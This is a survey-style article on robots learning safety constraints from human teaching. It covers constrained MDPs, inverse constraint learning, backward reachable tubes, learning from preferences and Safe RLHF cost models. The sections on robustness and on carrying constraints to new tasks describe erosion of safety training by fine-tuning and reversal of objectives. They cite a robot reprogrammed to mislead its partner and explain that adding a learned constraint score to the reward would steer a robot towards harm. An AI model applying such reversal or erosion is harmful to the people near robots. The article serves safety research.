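# Robustness and reversibility of safety constraints that robots learn from human teaching

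## What it means to teach a robot a safety constraint

A safety constraint is a limit on a robot's behaviour that holds whatever its task. Some limits are easy to write down. For example, a line of code can compare a motor's measured torque with its maximum. Much of what people mean by safe behaviour is harder to specify. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples. One is a surgical robot that handles soft tissue, where nobody has a good formula for staying minimally invasive. The other is a small drone flying near people, who differ in how fast they will let it pass. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) adds an off-road vehicle that must avoid terrain on which it would flip over. In such cases people can instead teach the robot by showing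 it the task done safely, rating what it does, pushing it back on course or stopping it.

Teaching a robot a safety constraint leaves two questions open. The first is whether the taught behaviour still prevents harm in situations the teacher never showed, since no teacher can show them all. The second is whether a change to the robot's objective would make it seek out the harm it learned to avoid, since somebody may later retrain the software that holds what it learned, adapt it to another job or tamper with it. Mistakes can be permanent. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Vision-Language-Action Safety* that no content filter can correct a misapplied surgical tool after the fact.

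### States, rewards and costs

A robot's *state* at any moment consists of the position of its joints, the objects around it, the people nearby, and anything else that affects what can happen next. When the robot takes an *action*, such as moving its arm a few centimetres, the state changes. The *policy* is the rule that picks the action, and is now usually a neural network. A real robot has only camera images and sensor readings, so its policy works from these observations rather than the full state. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions from the start of a run to its end.

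In reinforcement learning, the robot improves its policy by trial and error against a number called the *reward*, which it tries to make as large as possible over time. A delivery robot might earn reward for arriving and lose a little for every second on the way. Safety can enter through a separate number, the *cost*, which counts unsafe events. The standard model that keeps the two apart is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, credit to Eitan Altman's work of 1999:

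$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d$$

Here π is the policy, and r and c are the reward and cost of taking action a in state s at time t. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards and costs less weight. 𝔼 is the average over all the runs the policy might produce, and d is the limit on expected cost. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost is at most d.

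Because the constraint limits only the expected cost, a policy can satisfy it and still sometimes behave unsafely. Suppose that passing too close to a person has a cost of 1, the limit d is 0.1, and discounting is negligible. A policy that passes too close in one run out of ten then satisfies the constraint. Kushwaha and colleagues contrast this with a stricter requirement that the cost stay within its limit at every step, which is what one would want for preventing collisions. Setting d to zero makes the expected-cost constraint nearly as strict, because costs are never negative and so can average zero only if the robot practically never incurs any. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) calls a constraint with a limit of zero hard and one with a higher limit soft.

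A *penalty* is a different thing, although the two are easy to confuse. With a penalty the robot has only one number to maximise, the reward minus a multiple of the cost:

$$r(s,a)-\lambda\,c(s,a)$$

Such a robot will accept any unsafe event if the reward is large enough to outweigh the penalty, λ. People confuse penalties with constraints partly because many training programs use penalties to solve the constrained problem. These programs raise λ while the average cost is above the limit d and lower it when the average cost is below d. At the right value of λ, and under suitable mathematical conditions, the best policy for the penalised reward also solves the constrained problem.

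### How people teach

A *demonstration* is a recorded example of a person, or an expert controller, doing the task. A *rating* is a score or label that a person gives to something the robot did, and a *preference* is a choice between two of its runs. In a *correction*, the person changes a motion under way by pushing the arm aside or briefly taking over the controls. A *stop signal* only halts the robot. The teacher needs little skill to give one, as an early experiment with simple video games illustrates. In *Trial without Error* (2017), a human overseer guarded against outcomes the researchers had declared catastrophic, such as the paddle in the game Pong coming near the bottom of the screen. The overseer had to notice when a catastrophe was close and supply an action to avert it, but did not need to play well.

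These look like very different signals. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed that a robot can read all of them in one way, as a choice the person made among several things the robot might have done. When someone switches the robot off, the options were to let it carry on or to freeze it where it stood, and the person preferred the frozen version. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, use the same idea. For a preference, a correction or a stop, they take the probability that the person favours trajectory A over trajectory B to be

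$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{e^{\beta r(A)}}{e^{\beta r(A)}+e^{\beta r(B)}}$$

where r is the total reward the person has in mind and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is a coin toss. As β grows, each choice hardens into a plain inequality: A is worth at least as much as B. A demonstration amounts to many such inequalities at once, since the demonstrator passed over every other way of doing the task.

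This explains why some forms of teaching are more informative than others. Larian and colleagues compared them on a small simulated problem, measuring how many candidate rewards remained possible after five pieces of feedback of each kind. Demonstrations ruled out the most candidates and stop signals the fewest. With unlimited feedback, preferences ruled out more than demonstrations, while stop signals still ruled out the fewest. They also showed that even unlimited feedback can leave the reward ambiguous if it all comes from a single environment, which could be a problem for a robot that will work elsewhere. The approach also depends on correctly guessing which options the person had in mind, and Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong guess can lead the robot to the wrong reward.

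### Five places to store the lesson

The same teaching signal can end up in different parts of a robot's software. On the account just given, a stop signal is evidence about the reward. Feldman and colleagues instead had people stop a drone whenever its flight looked unsafe, marked out a region of states resembling those where people had stopped it, and used that region to raise a warning or switch the drone to a cautious backup mode. A lesson can end up in five main places: an inferred constraint, a reward or cost, the range of the training data, a separate guard, or the weights of a policy that copies behaviour.

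An inferred constraint is a set of forbidden states or actions that an algorithm works out from demonstrations that respect it. Researchers call this inference inverse constraint learning. The algorithm looks for behaviour that would have earned the expert more reward but that the expert avoided, and marks it as forbidden. It is not obvious which states the algorithm should mark. Qadri and colleagues distinguish two sets, using the example of a car driving through a forest. The *failure set* contains the states in which harm has already happened, such as the car having hit a tree. The *backward reachable tube* also includes the states from which the car can no longer avoid the tree, because it is too close and going too fast. Unlike the failure set, the tube depends on the car's brakes and steering.

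A lesson can also take the form of a learned reward or cost, which is a function, usually another neural network, that scores the robot's behaviour. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of current robot learning, describes systems that learn to recognise success from labelled examples, and others that fit a graded reward to people's choices between pairs of runs. The policy then trains against that score. Gao and colleagues warn that a score that is accurate on existing records may become unreliable during this training, because the policy can enter states absent from those records as it seeks a higher score.

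The third storage place involves no judgment of danger. In *offline reinforcement learning*, the robot learns from a fixed set of recorded data and makes no new trials, so it cannot check what an unrecorded action would do. These methods therefore use *pessimism*, which means assuming that actions missing from the data turn out badly. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) proved in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently pessimistic learner comes close to solving a CMDP that nobody wrote down. This CMDP has a cost of 1 for any combination of state and action outside the data, a cost of 0 for everything else, and a cost limit of zero. If the people who collected the data never let the robot reach over the stove, the absence of that action from the data works as a constraint.

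A *guard*, which engineers also call a safety filter, is a component separate from the policy that checks each proposed action and blocks or replaces the unsafe ones. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) divides it into three parts: a monitor that measures the remaining safety margin, a fallback policy that supplies a safe action, and a rule for when the fallback takes over. In most existing designs, that rule is a simple switch. The robot can stay safe even if its policy often proposes dangerous actions, as long as the monitor catches every one and the fallback has a safe action available.

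The remaining method is *behaviour cloning*, in which a network learns to copy demonstrated actions. Training adjusts the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, until the recorded action becomes the probable one given what the robot observed. According to the safety survey by Li and colleagues, this is how most vision-language-action (VLA) models learn. These are large neural networks that turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. If the demonstrators kept the knife away from people, the robot will tend to do so too. But the training objective has no term for harm, and the caution is spread through the same weights as the skill, with no list of forbidden states to inspect.

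### Robustness, reversal and erosion

*Robustness* here means how far a taught constraint still prevents harm under new situations, wrong labels or further training. It is a matter of degree, and a test can easily miss the situation that matters. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined VLA policies that other methods had trained not to carry out a particular task, such as turning on a stove in a simulated kitchen. Some of these policies did not turn on the stove when they controlled the robot from the start. In a second test, the original, unrestricted policy began the task and the restricted one took over partway through. Some policies that had passed the first test now turned the stove on in nearly every run after an early handover, and in every run after a later one. Their objectives had not changed, but the prohibition no longer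 worked from the state the robot had reached.

*Reversal* requires changing the objective so that the robot seeks the harm it was taught to avoid. The idea goes back to *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016), in which Vanderelst and Winfield changed a single line of code to make a robot that had helped its partner in a guessing game mislead that partner instead.

A robot can also lose a constraint without becoming inclined to cause harm. This is called *erosion*, and the best-known cases come from language models. Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it a little further on data for a particular job. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) describes how this can weaken the model's earlier safety training even when the new data are harmless. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) cites work in which just ten examples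 designed for the purpose were enough to weaken a model's safety training.

In the penalised reward above, erosion means that λ shrinks towards zero, and reversal means that it changes sign. A robot whose constraint has eroded may brush against a person who is standing on its quickest path, while one whose constraint has reversed would leave that path to make contact. Erosion is a failure of robustness and can happen by accident during routine retraining. Whether the constraint can be reversed is a further property of the design, because a reversible lesson could be used to guide the robot towards causing harm.

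### A robot with a hot pot

The comparisons below use the example of a robot that has to carry a pot of boiling water from a kitchen stove to the table. The short route takes 10 seconds and passes close to a person, which counts as a cost of 1. The long route goes around the person, takes 14 seconds, and has a cost of 0. The reward is minus the time in seconds, so the short route has the higher reward, −10 compared with −14.

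Now give one robot a penalty of 10 per unit of cost, and another the constraint that the cost must be 0.

| Route | Time | Cost | Score with a penalty of 10 | Open to the robot if cost must be 0? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, close to the person | 10 s | 1 | −10 − 10 = −20 | No |
| Long, around the person | 14 s | 0 | −14 | Yes |

The robot with the penalty takes the long route because −14 is better than −20, while the robot with the constraint takes it because the short one is forbidden. Any penalty above 4, the number of seconds that the short route saves, would have given the same result. Neither watching the robots nor comparing them with demonstrations of the long route reveals which is which, since both reproduce the demonstrations perfectly. The survey of inverse constrained reinforcement learning by Liu and colleagues contains a similar case, in which an expert always takes a path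 worth 9 over one worth 10. Either a rule against the path worth 10 or a penalty of slightly more than 1 on it would explain the choice. The two kitchen robots behave differently only when something changes, such as the scale or sign of the reward.

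## Inferring a constraint from safe demonstrations

The person who carried the hot pot along the 14-second route gave up the 4 extra points that the 10-second route would have earned. If the person was competent, some constraint must have ruled out the shorter route. Inverse constraint learning tries to infer that constraint. Most versions require the task's reward to be known, because what the demonstrator gave up can't be determined without it.

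### Shortcuts the expert did not take

In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) give a small example in which a simulated robot crosses a five-by-five grid by the shortest path that avoids a U-shaped forbidden region. The algorithm is not given this region, so any of the 25 cells might be forbidden, and there are initially 2²⁵, or about 33.6 million, possible maps. A demonstration rules out every map that marks a cell on its path as forbidden. It also rules out every map in which a shorter path between the same start and goal is safe, because the demonstrator would have taken that path.

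| Demonstrations | Maps left, using only the cells crossed | Maps left, also using the shorter paths not taken |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

The last three maps cannot be told apart because no task has a shorter path that runs through only one of the two cells on which they differ. One map forbids the first cell, another forbids the second, and the third forbids both.

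More generally, a place that nobody visited may be forbidden or merely useless. Suppose the kitchen has another route, past the window, that takes 16 seconds. A demonstrator in a hurry would never use it, so the demonstrations contain no evidence about whether it is safe. Chou and colleagues proved that even perfect demonstrations can establish for certain only the outer rim of a forbidden region, and that this rim is no thicker than the distance the robot can cover in one time step. Any path to the middle of the region has to cross the rim, so a forbidden rim is enough to explain why nobody took it. The demonstrator's goal also matters. If the goal is to minimize path length, a demonstration that runs straight along a wall reveals nothing about the wall, because a straight path is the shortest with or without it.

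### A game with two levels

Listing every possible map is hopeless for a robot with cameras and a dozen joints. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, replaced the list with a game between two optimisation procedures, one of which looks for rewarding behaviour while the other looks for a constraint that would forbid it. Write J(π, f) for the expected total of a quantity f over a run of policy π. There are K tasks, each with a known reward r_k and an expert policy π_k^E that supplies the demonstrations. In round n, the inner level trains a policy for each task under the current guess ĉ_n at the constraint:

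$$\pi_{k,n}=\arg\max_{\pi}\ J(\pi,r_k)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\pi,\hat c_n)\le\delta$$

The outer level then picks the constraint that best separates the trained policies from the experts. Apart from a term that steadies the choice from round to round, it is

$$\hat c_{n+1}=\arg\max_{c\in\mathcal C}\ \frac{1}{nK}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[J(\pi_{k,i},c)-J(\pi^{E}_{k},c)\Big]$$

where 𝒞 is the set of constraints under consideration, for example all those that a certain neural network can represent. In practice, this step amounts to training a classifier to tell the states that the learner visits from the states that the expert visits. The sum runs over the policies of all earlier rounds, so that closing off one shortcut does not reopen another.

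In the kitchen, the first guess might forbid nothing, so the trained policy takes the 10-second route and the outer level marks the states close to the person. Suppose there is also a 12-second route that squeezes behind the person's chair. The retrained policy takes it, and the outer level marks it too because the expert never used it. The fastest route left is the demonstrated one, which takes 14 seconds. Once the policy takes that route, the game ends, because no constraint can separate two policies that behave alike.

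For a single task, with δ set to the expert's own cost under the guessed constraint, Kim and colleagues proved that at least one round of the game yields a constraint whose best policy π satisfies

$$J(\pi,r)\ge J(\pi^{E},r)\qquad\text{and}\qquad J(\pi,c^{*})-J(\pi^{E},c^{*})\le\bar\varepsilon\,T$$

Here c* is the true constraint, T is the length of a run, and ε̄ is how far the outer level's choices fell short, on average, of the best single choice in hindsight. With enough rounds, ε̄ goes to zero, so the robot earns at least as much reward as the expert and is practically as safe. The proof requires c* to be in 𝒞. The safety guarantee is also relative to the expert, so a robot taught by someone who sometimes brushes past people may do the same. The proof shows that obeying the learned constraint works on the demonstrated task, but not that the learned constraint equals c*.

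That last gap causes trouble when the robot gets a different task. Training programs usually reward a policy for some randomness to keep it exploring, so the learner visits every state it can reach at least occasionally. Marking any state that the expert never visited then widens the separation, and the game tends to forbid everything the expert did not do. The route past the window becomes forbidden along with the route past the person. This does no harm while the robot carries pots to the table, but it would prevent the robot from watering the plants on the windowsill.

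Kim and colleagues' remedy is to demonstrate several tasks that share one constraint. They tested it on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze whose walls the robot could walk through for a penalty of 1 per step. They gave the algorithm expert runs for ten tasks, each with a different combination of start and goal. A constraint learned from one task contained imaginary walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and then taking their average or maximum did not help either. Only training one constraint on all the data recovered the approximate layout of the maze.

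A single task was enough to learn a very simple constraint. In tests where the algorithm was given the constraint's form, a straight-line limit on speed or position, the learned limit converged to the true one. With random noise added to the expert's actions, the learned limit no longer matched the true one exactly, but the resulting policy was as safe as the expert and earned more reward.

### Mixtures of safe behaviour

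Knowing the demonstrator's reward is a strong requirement. Drivers, for example, have different destinations and preferred speeds, and no one has written down what each of them is maximising. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) removes this requirement. Its method, Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL), treats any mixture of the demonstrated behaviours as safe, without needing to know what reward the demonstrators gave up.

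The method describes each demonstrated policy π_i by a short list of numbers f(π_i), the expected totals of certain features over a run. Features might be the seconds spent close to a person or the number of crashes. The safe set then consists of every policy whose features are a weighted average of those demonstrated:

$$\mathcal S=\Big\{\pi\ :\ f(\pi)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i\,f(\pi_i),\ \ w_i\ge 0,\ \ \sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i=1\Big\}$$

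Suppose one demonstrator spends 2 seconds per run near people and none near the stove, and another spends none near people and 6 near the stove. A policy that averages 1 second near people and 3 near the stove is in the safe set, although nobody demonstrated it. A policy that spends 2 seconds near people and 6 near the stove is not in the set. Each of those times occurred in a safe run, but together they might exceed a limit that neither exceeds alone.

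Lindner and colleagues proved that every policy in this set respects the true constraints, assuming that all the demonstrations are safe and that each true cost is a weighted sum of the chosen features. Under these assumptions, the expected cost of a mixture is the same mixture of the demonstrators' expected costs, so it stays below the limit if theirs do. The demonstrators need not be optimal, and the algorithm does not need a model of how the robot moves, though it does need enough sample runs to estimate the features. The set cannot safely be made larger, because any policy outside it would violate some constraints that are consistent with all the demonstrations. Individual runs can still exceed the limits, which apply only to expected cost.

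This approach makes the robot cautious. Kim and colleagues objected that a robot limited to recombining old behaviour cannot really generalise and may do very badly on a new task. Lindner and colleagues' own experiments partly support the objection. In 10-by-10 grids, they compared CoCoRL with an idealised imitator that picked whichever demonstrated policy scored best on the new task. The two performed identically, even with new goals, as long as the robot moved in the same way as in the demonstrations. When the demonstrations came from a grid where one move in five was random and the test grid had no randomness, the imitator broke the constraints and CoCoRL did not.

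In a simulated four-way intersection, CoCoRL learned from drivers turning left and right and then had to drive straight on. It stayed safe, even when the other cars changed from very defensive during the demonstrations to very aggressive. But it needed about 200 demonstrations to drive well. When the safe set was small, CoCoRL occasionally found no policy inside it and defaulted to standing still before the intersection.

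### Failure, or the point of no return?

Qadri and colleagues showed that even when demonstrations are plentiful and the algorithm knows the reward, the two-level game in general recovers the backward reachable tube rather than the constraint that the expert had in mind. If that constraint is the positions of the trees in a forest, the tube also includes the states in which a crash has become inevitable.

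The argument compares a driver who avoids hitting trees with one who avoids the whole tube, which contains the trees and every state from which hitting one is inevitable. A driver who never hits a tree can never enter the tube, and a driver who never enters the tube can never hit a tree. Both drivers therefore have the same policies to choose from, and for any given reward they choose the same best ones. So no number of safe demonstrations can reveal whether a driver was avoiding the trees or the tube.

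What breaks the tie is the way the game picks its constraint. In the first round nothing is forbidden, and a learner with some randomness visits every state. The best possible classifier between the two sets of visits gives state s the score

$$\hat c(s)=\log\frac{\rho_{\text{learner}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)}$$

where ρ is how often each of them visits s. The score is infinite wherever the expert never goes, and the expert never goes into the tube. If the expert visits every other state at least occasionally, the states with an infinite score are exactly the tube. That condition is demanding, and it is the one that fails when a demonstrator has no reason to go past the window. The tube is therefore the best case. With thinner demonstrations, the learned constraint covers the tube plus whatever else the demonstrators left out, and Qadri and colleagues suggest pooling many tasks to fill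 in the missing safe states.

They tested the theory on two simulated cars steering around a circular obstacle. One could change its speed and heading by up to 1.5 units, the other by only 0.7. For each car, they collected demonstrations for about 200 start-goal pairs, ran Kim and colleagues' algorithm, and compared the result with the true tube, computed with a standard numerical method from control engineering. The learned constraints resembled the true tubes, and the less agile car's constraint was larger. They attribute the remaining errors to parts of the space that had few demonstrations. For the agile car, the tube was barely larger than the obstacle. This may be why earlier researchers, who mostly used agile simulated robots, thought they were recovering the failure set.

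### The same constraint on another robot

Because a tube depends on brakes and steering, one learned from demonstrations on one robot may be wrong for another. Braking in a straight line shows by how much. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), a dissertation on collision avoidance, works out the case of a robot heading for a wall. At speed v, with a maximum deceleration u, it needs a distance of

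$$d=\frac{v^{2}}{2u}$$

to stop. Any closer and the collision is inevitable.

From 10 m/s, a car that can brake at 5 m/s² needs 10 metres to stop, while a loaded van that can brake at only 2 m/s² needs 25. A constraint learned from expert demonstrations with the car therefore permits a speed of 10 m/s at 15 metres from a wall. The car would stop with 5 metres to spare, but the van, braking as hard as it can, would hit the wall at about 6.3 m/s.

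| Distance from the wall at 10 m/s | Car (needs 10 m) | Van (needs 25 m) | Constraint learned from the car | Constraint learned from the van |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m | Hits the wall | Hits the wall | Forbids | Forbids |
| 15 m | Can stop | Hits the wall | Permits | Forbids |
| 30 m | Can stop | Can stop | Permits | Permits |

It is dangerous to use the car's constraint to check whether the van's present state is safe. A monitor that sounds an alarm or applies the brakes when the van enters a forbidden state would react at 10 metres, 15 metres too late. Planning with the constraint avoids this delay. Qadri and colleagues analysed training a new policy for the new robot, using that robot's own dynamics and requiring it never to enter the borrowed forbidden set. That set includes the wall, so a policy trained with the van's real brakes can keep out of it only by slowing down in time, which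 here means braking from 25 metres. In general, such a policy is either as good as one trained with the robot's own tube or more cautious than necessary. For example, a car that borrowed the van's constraint would have to keep 25 metres away at a speed from which it can stop in 10. Sometimes no policy can satisfy the borrowed constraint.

Qadri and colleagues propose to get closer to the failure set by learning a constraint from each of several robots and keeping only the states that all the constraints forbid. For the car and the van, this would leave the car's tube. The result can be no smaller than the tube of the most agile robot, and checking the van's present state against it would still be unsafe. They also suggest describing situations by features that do not depend on how a robot moves. CoCoRL can do this when harm itself is among its features. In the intersection experiment, the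 features counted crashes and departures from the road, which count the same whatever a vehicle's brakes. *Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning* (2026) addresses a related problem, in which a robot's movements differ slightly from those its model predicts. The method learns how much clearance the demonstrators kept between chosen points, then plans with that clearance plus a margin for the expected error.

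### Newer methods

The two-level game must retrain a policy in every round, and a robot makes mistakes while training. Two methods published in 2026 avoid parts of this process in different ways.

*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) presents SafeQIL, an algorithm that aims to keep a robot safe without recovering the constraint. It works on the robot's Q-values, which are estimates of how much reward will follow from each action in each state. A classifier estimates how likely a state is to belong to the demonstrations. The robot learns from the task reward as usual in familiar states but receives a penalty instead in unfamiliar ones, where SafeQIL also lowers any Q-value that exceeds that of the most similar demonstrated state. The robot therefore has little incentive to leave familiar states for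 a large but doubtful reward, and some incentive to return if it does.

They trained it with 40 human demonstrations on each of four simulated tasks: driving to a goal among obstacles, circling inside a boundary, and two in which a small car presses buttons or pushes an object. The table gives the average reward per episode, followed by the average cost. The comparison methods are SAC, a standard learning method that does not account for safety, and VICRL, an earlier method that infers a constraint.

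| Task | SAC, no constraint | VICRL | SafeQIL | Human demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 27.5 / 49.2 | 21.9 / 63.0 | 5.3 / 34.2 | 11.4 / 0 |
| Circle | 58.8 / 392.2 | 26.3 / 5.5 | 27.1 / 29.3 | 24.3 / 0 |
| Button | 19.5 / 299.3 | −14.1 / 34.7 | −3.8 / 70.1 | 14.1 / 0 |
| Push | 1.5 / 245.4 | −9.1 / 55.8 | −0.6 / 57.2 | 7.5 / 0 |

SafeQIL cut the cost by between 30% and 93% compared with the unconstrained learner. VICRL was safer on three of the tasks, but on two of those it earned far less reward. The people, shown in the last column, never incurred any cost, and on three of the four tasks they also earned more reward than SafeQIL. The robot had 40 safe examples of each task and still learned to behave unsafely. Its cost on the button task also varied so much between training runs that the standard deviation, 73, was larger than the average.

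Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, kept the aim of recovering a constraint but wanted to do so without the robot ever behaving unsafely. Earlier methods learn what unsafe behaviour looks like either by letting the robot explore or from recordings that include violations. Theirs generates the unsafe examples in imagination. It first fits a model of the robot's movement to the safe demonstrations. It then takes a short stretch of a demonstration, varies the actions at random, and uses the model to predict what would have happened. Each variation of H steps gets the score

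$$\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{h}\,r(s_h,a_h)+\gamma^{H}\,V(s_H)$$

where V is the most reward that the robot could still earn safely from the state in which the variation ends. If a variation scores higher than the demonstration itself, it must have broken the constraint somewhere. Otherwise the expert could have done the same and earned more, and would not have been optimal. Including V prevents a mistake, because without it a variation could look better merely by grabbing some reward early and ending up in a bad position. The algorithm trains the constraint to forbid the higher-scoring variations. It also uses the demonstrations directly, through equations known as the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which express the fact that an optimal expert stops pursuing reward only where a constraint pushes back.

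In four simulated mazes, the method's map of the forbidden region overlapped the true one by 0.71 on average, where 1 is a perfect match. ICSDICE, the main earlier method that works from recordings, reached 0.43 although it also had recordings of unsafe behaviour. On five simulated walking and running robots, the new method reduced violations by 35% to 97% relative to ICSDICE. For one four-legged robot, violations fell from 87.5 steps per thousand to 2.8, but reward also fell by about a tenth.

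These results again come from simulation, and the proof assumes an optimal expert, a correct model of movement and the true V, whereas the algorithm has to learn the model and V. Zhang and colleagues also ran a simpler test, in which the task was to recover the furthest back that a robot may go, whose true value was −3. Their method estimated −2.98 for one robot and −2.05 for another. The second estimate forbids some safe ground, while ICSDICE's estimate for the same robot, −3.99, permits nearly a full unit of forbidden ground.

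### Carrying a constraint to a new task

Inferred constraints are useful mainly because they should still apply when the task changes. Breaking a plate is bad whether the robot is serving dinner or clearing up. Kim and colleagues worked out two conditions under which a constraint learned on old tasks protects the robot on new ones. The stricter condition is that the robot recovers the constraint exactly, which requires as many independent expert policies as there are combinations of state and action. Even the grid of 25 cells with eight moves would need 200 policies, each limited by the constraint. The easier condition is that the new task comes from the same range of tasks as the old ones, and that there are enough old ones. The robot will then be about as safe and successful as the experts on average. The number of tasks needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints.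 But the constraint can still fail badly on an individual task, and the result doesn't cover new kinds of tasks.

How the robot represents what it learned matters as much as the data. Suppose the kitchen robot has learned a penalty of 5 for passing close to the person. That penalty is enough to keep it away on the old errand, but on a new one where the shortcut saves 6 seconds, the robot will take it. A constraint that forbids passing close to the person would still prevent this. Lindner and colleagues proved that in some cases no single penalty can explain the expert's behaviour on two tasks, even when both rewards are known. In their driving experiment, the methods that learned a penalty usually avoided crashes but broke speed limits and followed other cars too closely. These violations became much more frequent when the task changed, probably because the penalty was no longer the right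 size. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by setting the constraint's weight separately for each task.

*Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023) reports a robot that learned to keep its distance from a wall and then followed a differently shaped wall without colliding. The constraint transferred because it was defined by distance to the wall rather than by particular places in the room. Some researchers now use inverse constraint learning to build barrier functions from expert demonstrations. A separate safety filter can then apply these functions to whatever policy the robot is running.

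All of these methods assume that the experts share one constraint across tasks, so they cannot adapt it when a new task requires a different one. For example, a robot that learned to stay a metre away from people from demonstrations of carrying hot pots will be unable to hand anyone a cup of water, and nothing in the demonstrations shows that the rule applied only to hot pots.

The most extreme change of task is to reverse the reward. If someone multiplied the kitchen robot's reward by −1, it would dawdle, since taking more time would now raise its score. It would not seek contact with the person, and a constraint against passing close to them would still apply. But the reversed reward would draw the robot towards states that no demonstrator had any reason to visit. A constraint that forbids every unvisited state would keep the robot out of them, while one that forbids only the shortcuts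 the expert declined would let it in, whether or not they were safe. CoCoRL's guarantee covers any reward, including a reversed one, as long as its assumptions hold.

To make the robot seek harm, someone would have to alter the constraint itself, for instance by adding the learned score ĉ to the reward and removing the limit. More accurate learning would then make the robot more dangerous to people nearby. A robot rewarded for entering an accurate backward reachable tube would not need to aim at anyone, because once inside the tube it could not avoid a collision.

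## Learning what is unsafe from human ratings and corrections

Inferring a constraint from demonstrations requires someone who can do the task well. But many people who could not fly a drone through a crowd can watch two recordings of such a flight and pick the safer one. An algorithm can turn these judgments into a score used to train the robot. The score will be less reliable if the judgments are careless, biased or dishonest.

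### From comparisons to a score

Most methods start from the formula in the first section for the probability that a person favours one trajectory over another. Statisticians call it the Bradley–Terry model. With the reliability β set to 1, it depends only on the difference between two scores:

$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\sigma\big(R(A)-R(B)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here R is the *reward model*, a neural network that gives each run a score. Training adjusts the network to minimise the loss

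$$\mathcal L(R)=-\sum_i \log\sigma\big(R(A_i)-R(B_i)\big)$$

where A_i is the run that the rater preferred in comparison i and B_i is the other one. The loss is small when preferred runs score higher, and large when the network confidently predicts the wrong choice.

Suppose ten people compare the kitchen robot's two routes, and nine prefer the long one. If both routes have the same score, the total loss is 6.93. The loss is lowest, at 3.25, when the long route scores log(9/1), or about 2.2, points more. At that gap, the predicted probability that a person prefers the long route is exactly 90%. Widening the gap to 4 points raises the loss to 4.18, because the one dissenting label becomes very improbable.

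Adding 100 points to every score would leave the loss unchanged. Comparisons can therefore rank runs from safest to most dangerous, but they cannot establish which score separates safe runs from dangerous ones. Even the top-ranked run is dangerous if every run the raters saw was dangerous.

### Separate scores for reward and cost

Asking people only which run is better overall also hides how much of their preference comes from safety. Suppose raters favour the long route by 1 point. They might give it 4 points for safety and subtract 3 for the lost time, or they might give it 1 point for safety and not care about time. On an errand where the shortcut saves twice as much time, the first group would favour the shortcut by 2 points, while the second would still favour the long route by 1. The overall score from the first errand is the same in both cases, so the robot cannot tell from it which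 route people would prefer on the second.

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, addressed this problem for language models. The name refers to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of training a model against a reward learned from people's choices. They asked paid raters to label each answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, and then to rank pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model in the usual way. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels together trained a *cost model*, C, with the loss

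$$\mathcal L(C)=-\sum_{\text{pairs}}\log\sigma\big(C(\text{more harmful})-C(\text{less harmful})\big)-\sum_{\text{answers}}\log\sigma\big(s\,C(\text{answer})\big)$$

where s is +1 for an answer labelled harmful and −1 for a harmless one. The second sum supplies the missing zero point, since it pushes the cost of harmful answers above zero and that of harmless ones below. Dai and colleagues then used the two scores as the reward and cost of a CMDP, with an adjustable penalty weight.

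Separate questions made the raters more consistent. They agreed with one another on 69.00% of helpfulness judgments and 66.53% of safety judgments, compared with 61.65% when they gave one overall preference. A model trained on the overall preferences became more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than with separate scores. Dai and colleagues also tried subtracting the cost from the reward at seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100, and none did as well as the adjustable weight. After three rounds of the full method, the share of harmful answers to their test questions had fallen from 53.08% to 2.45%. Questions designed to provoke harmful answers, which the researchers added from the second round on, also contributed to this fall. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) likewise reports that separate labels improved both helpfulness and harmlessness more than overall preferences did.

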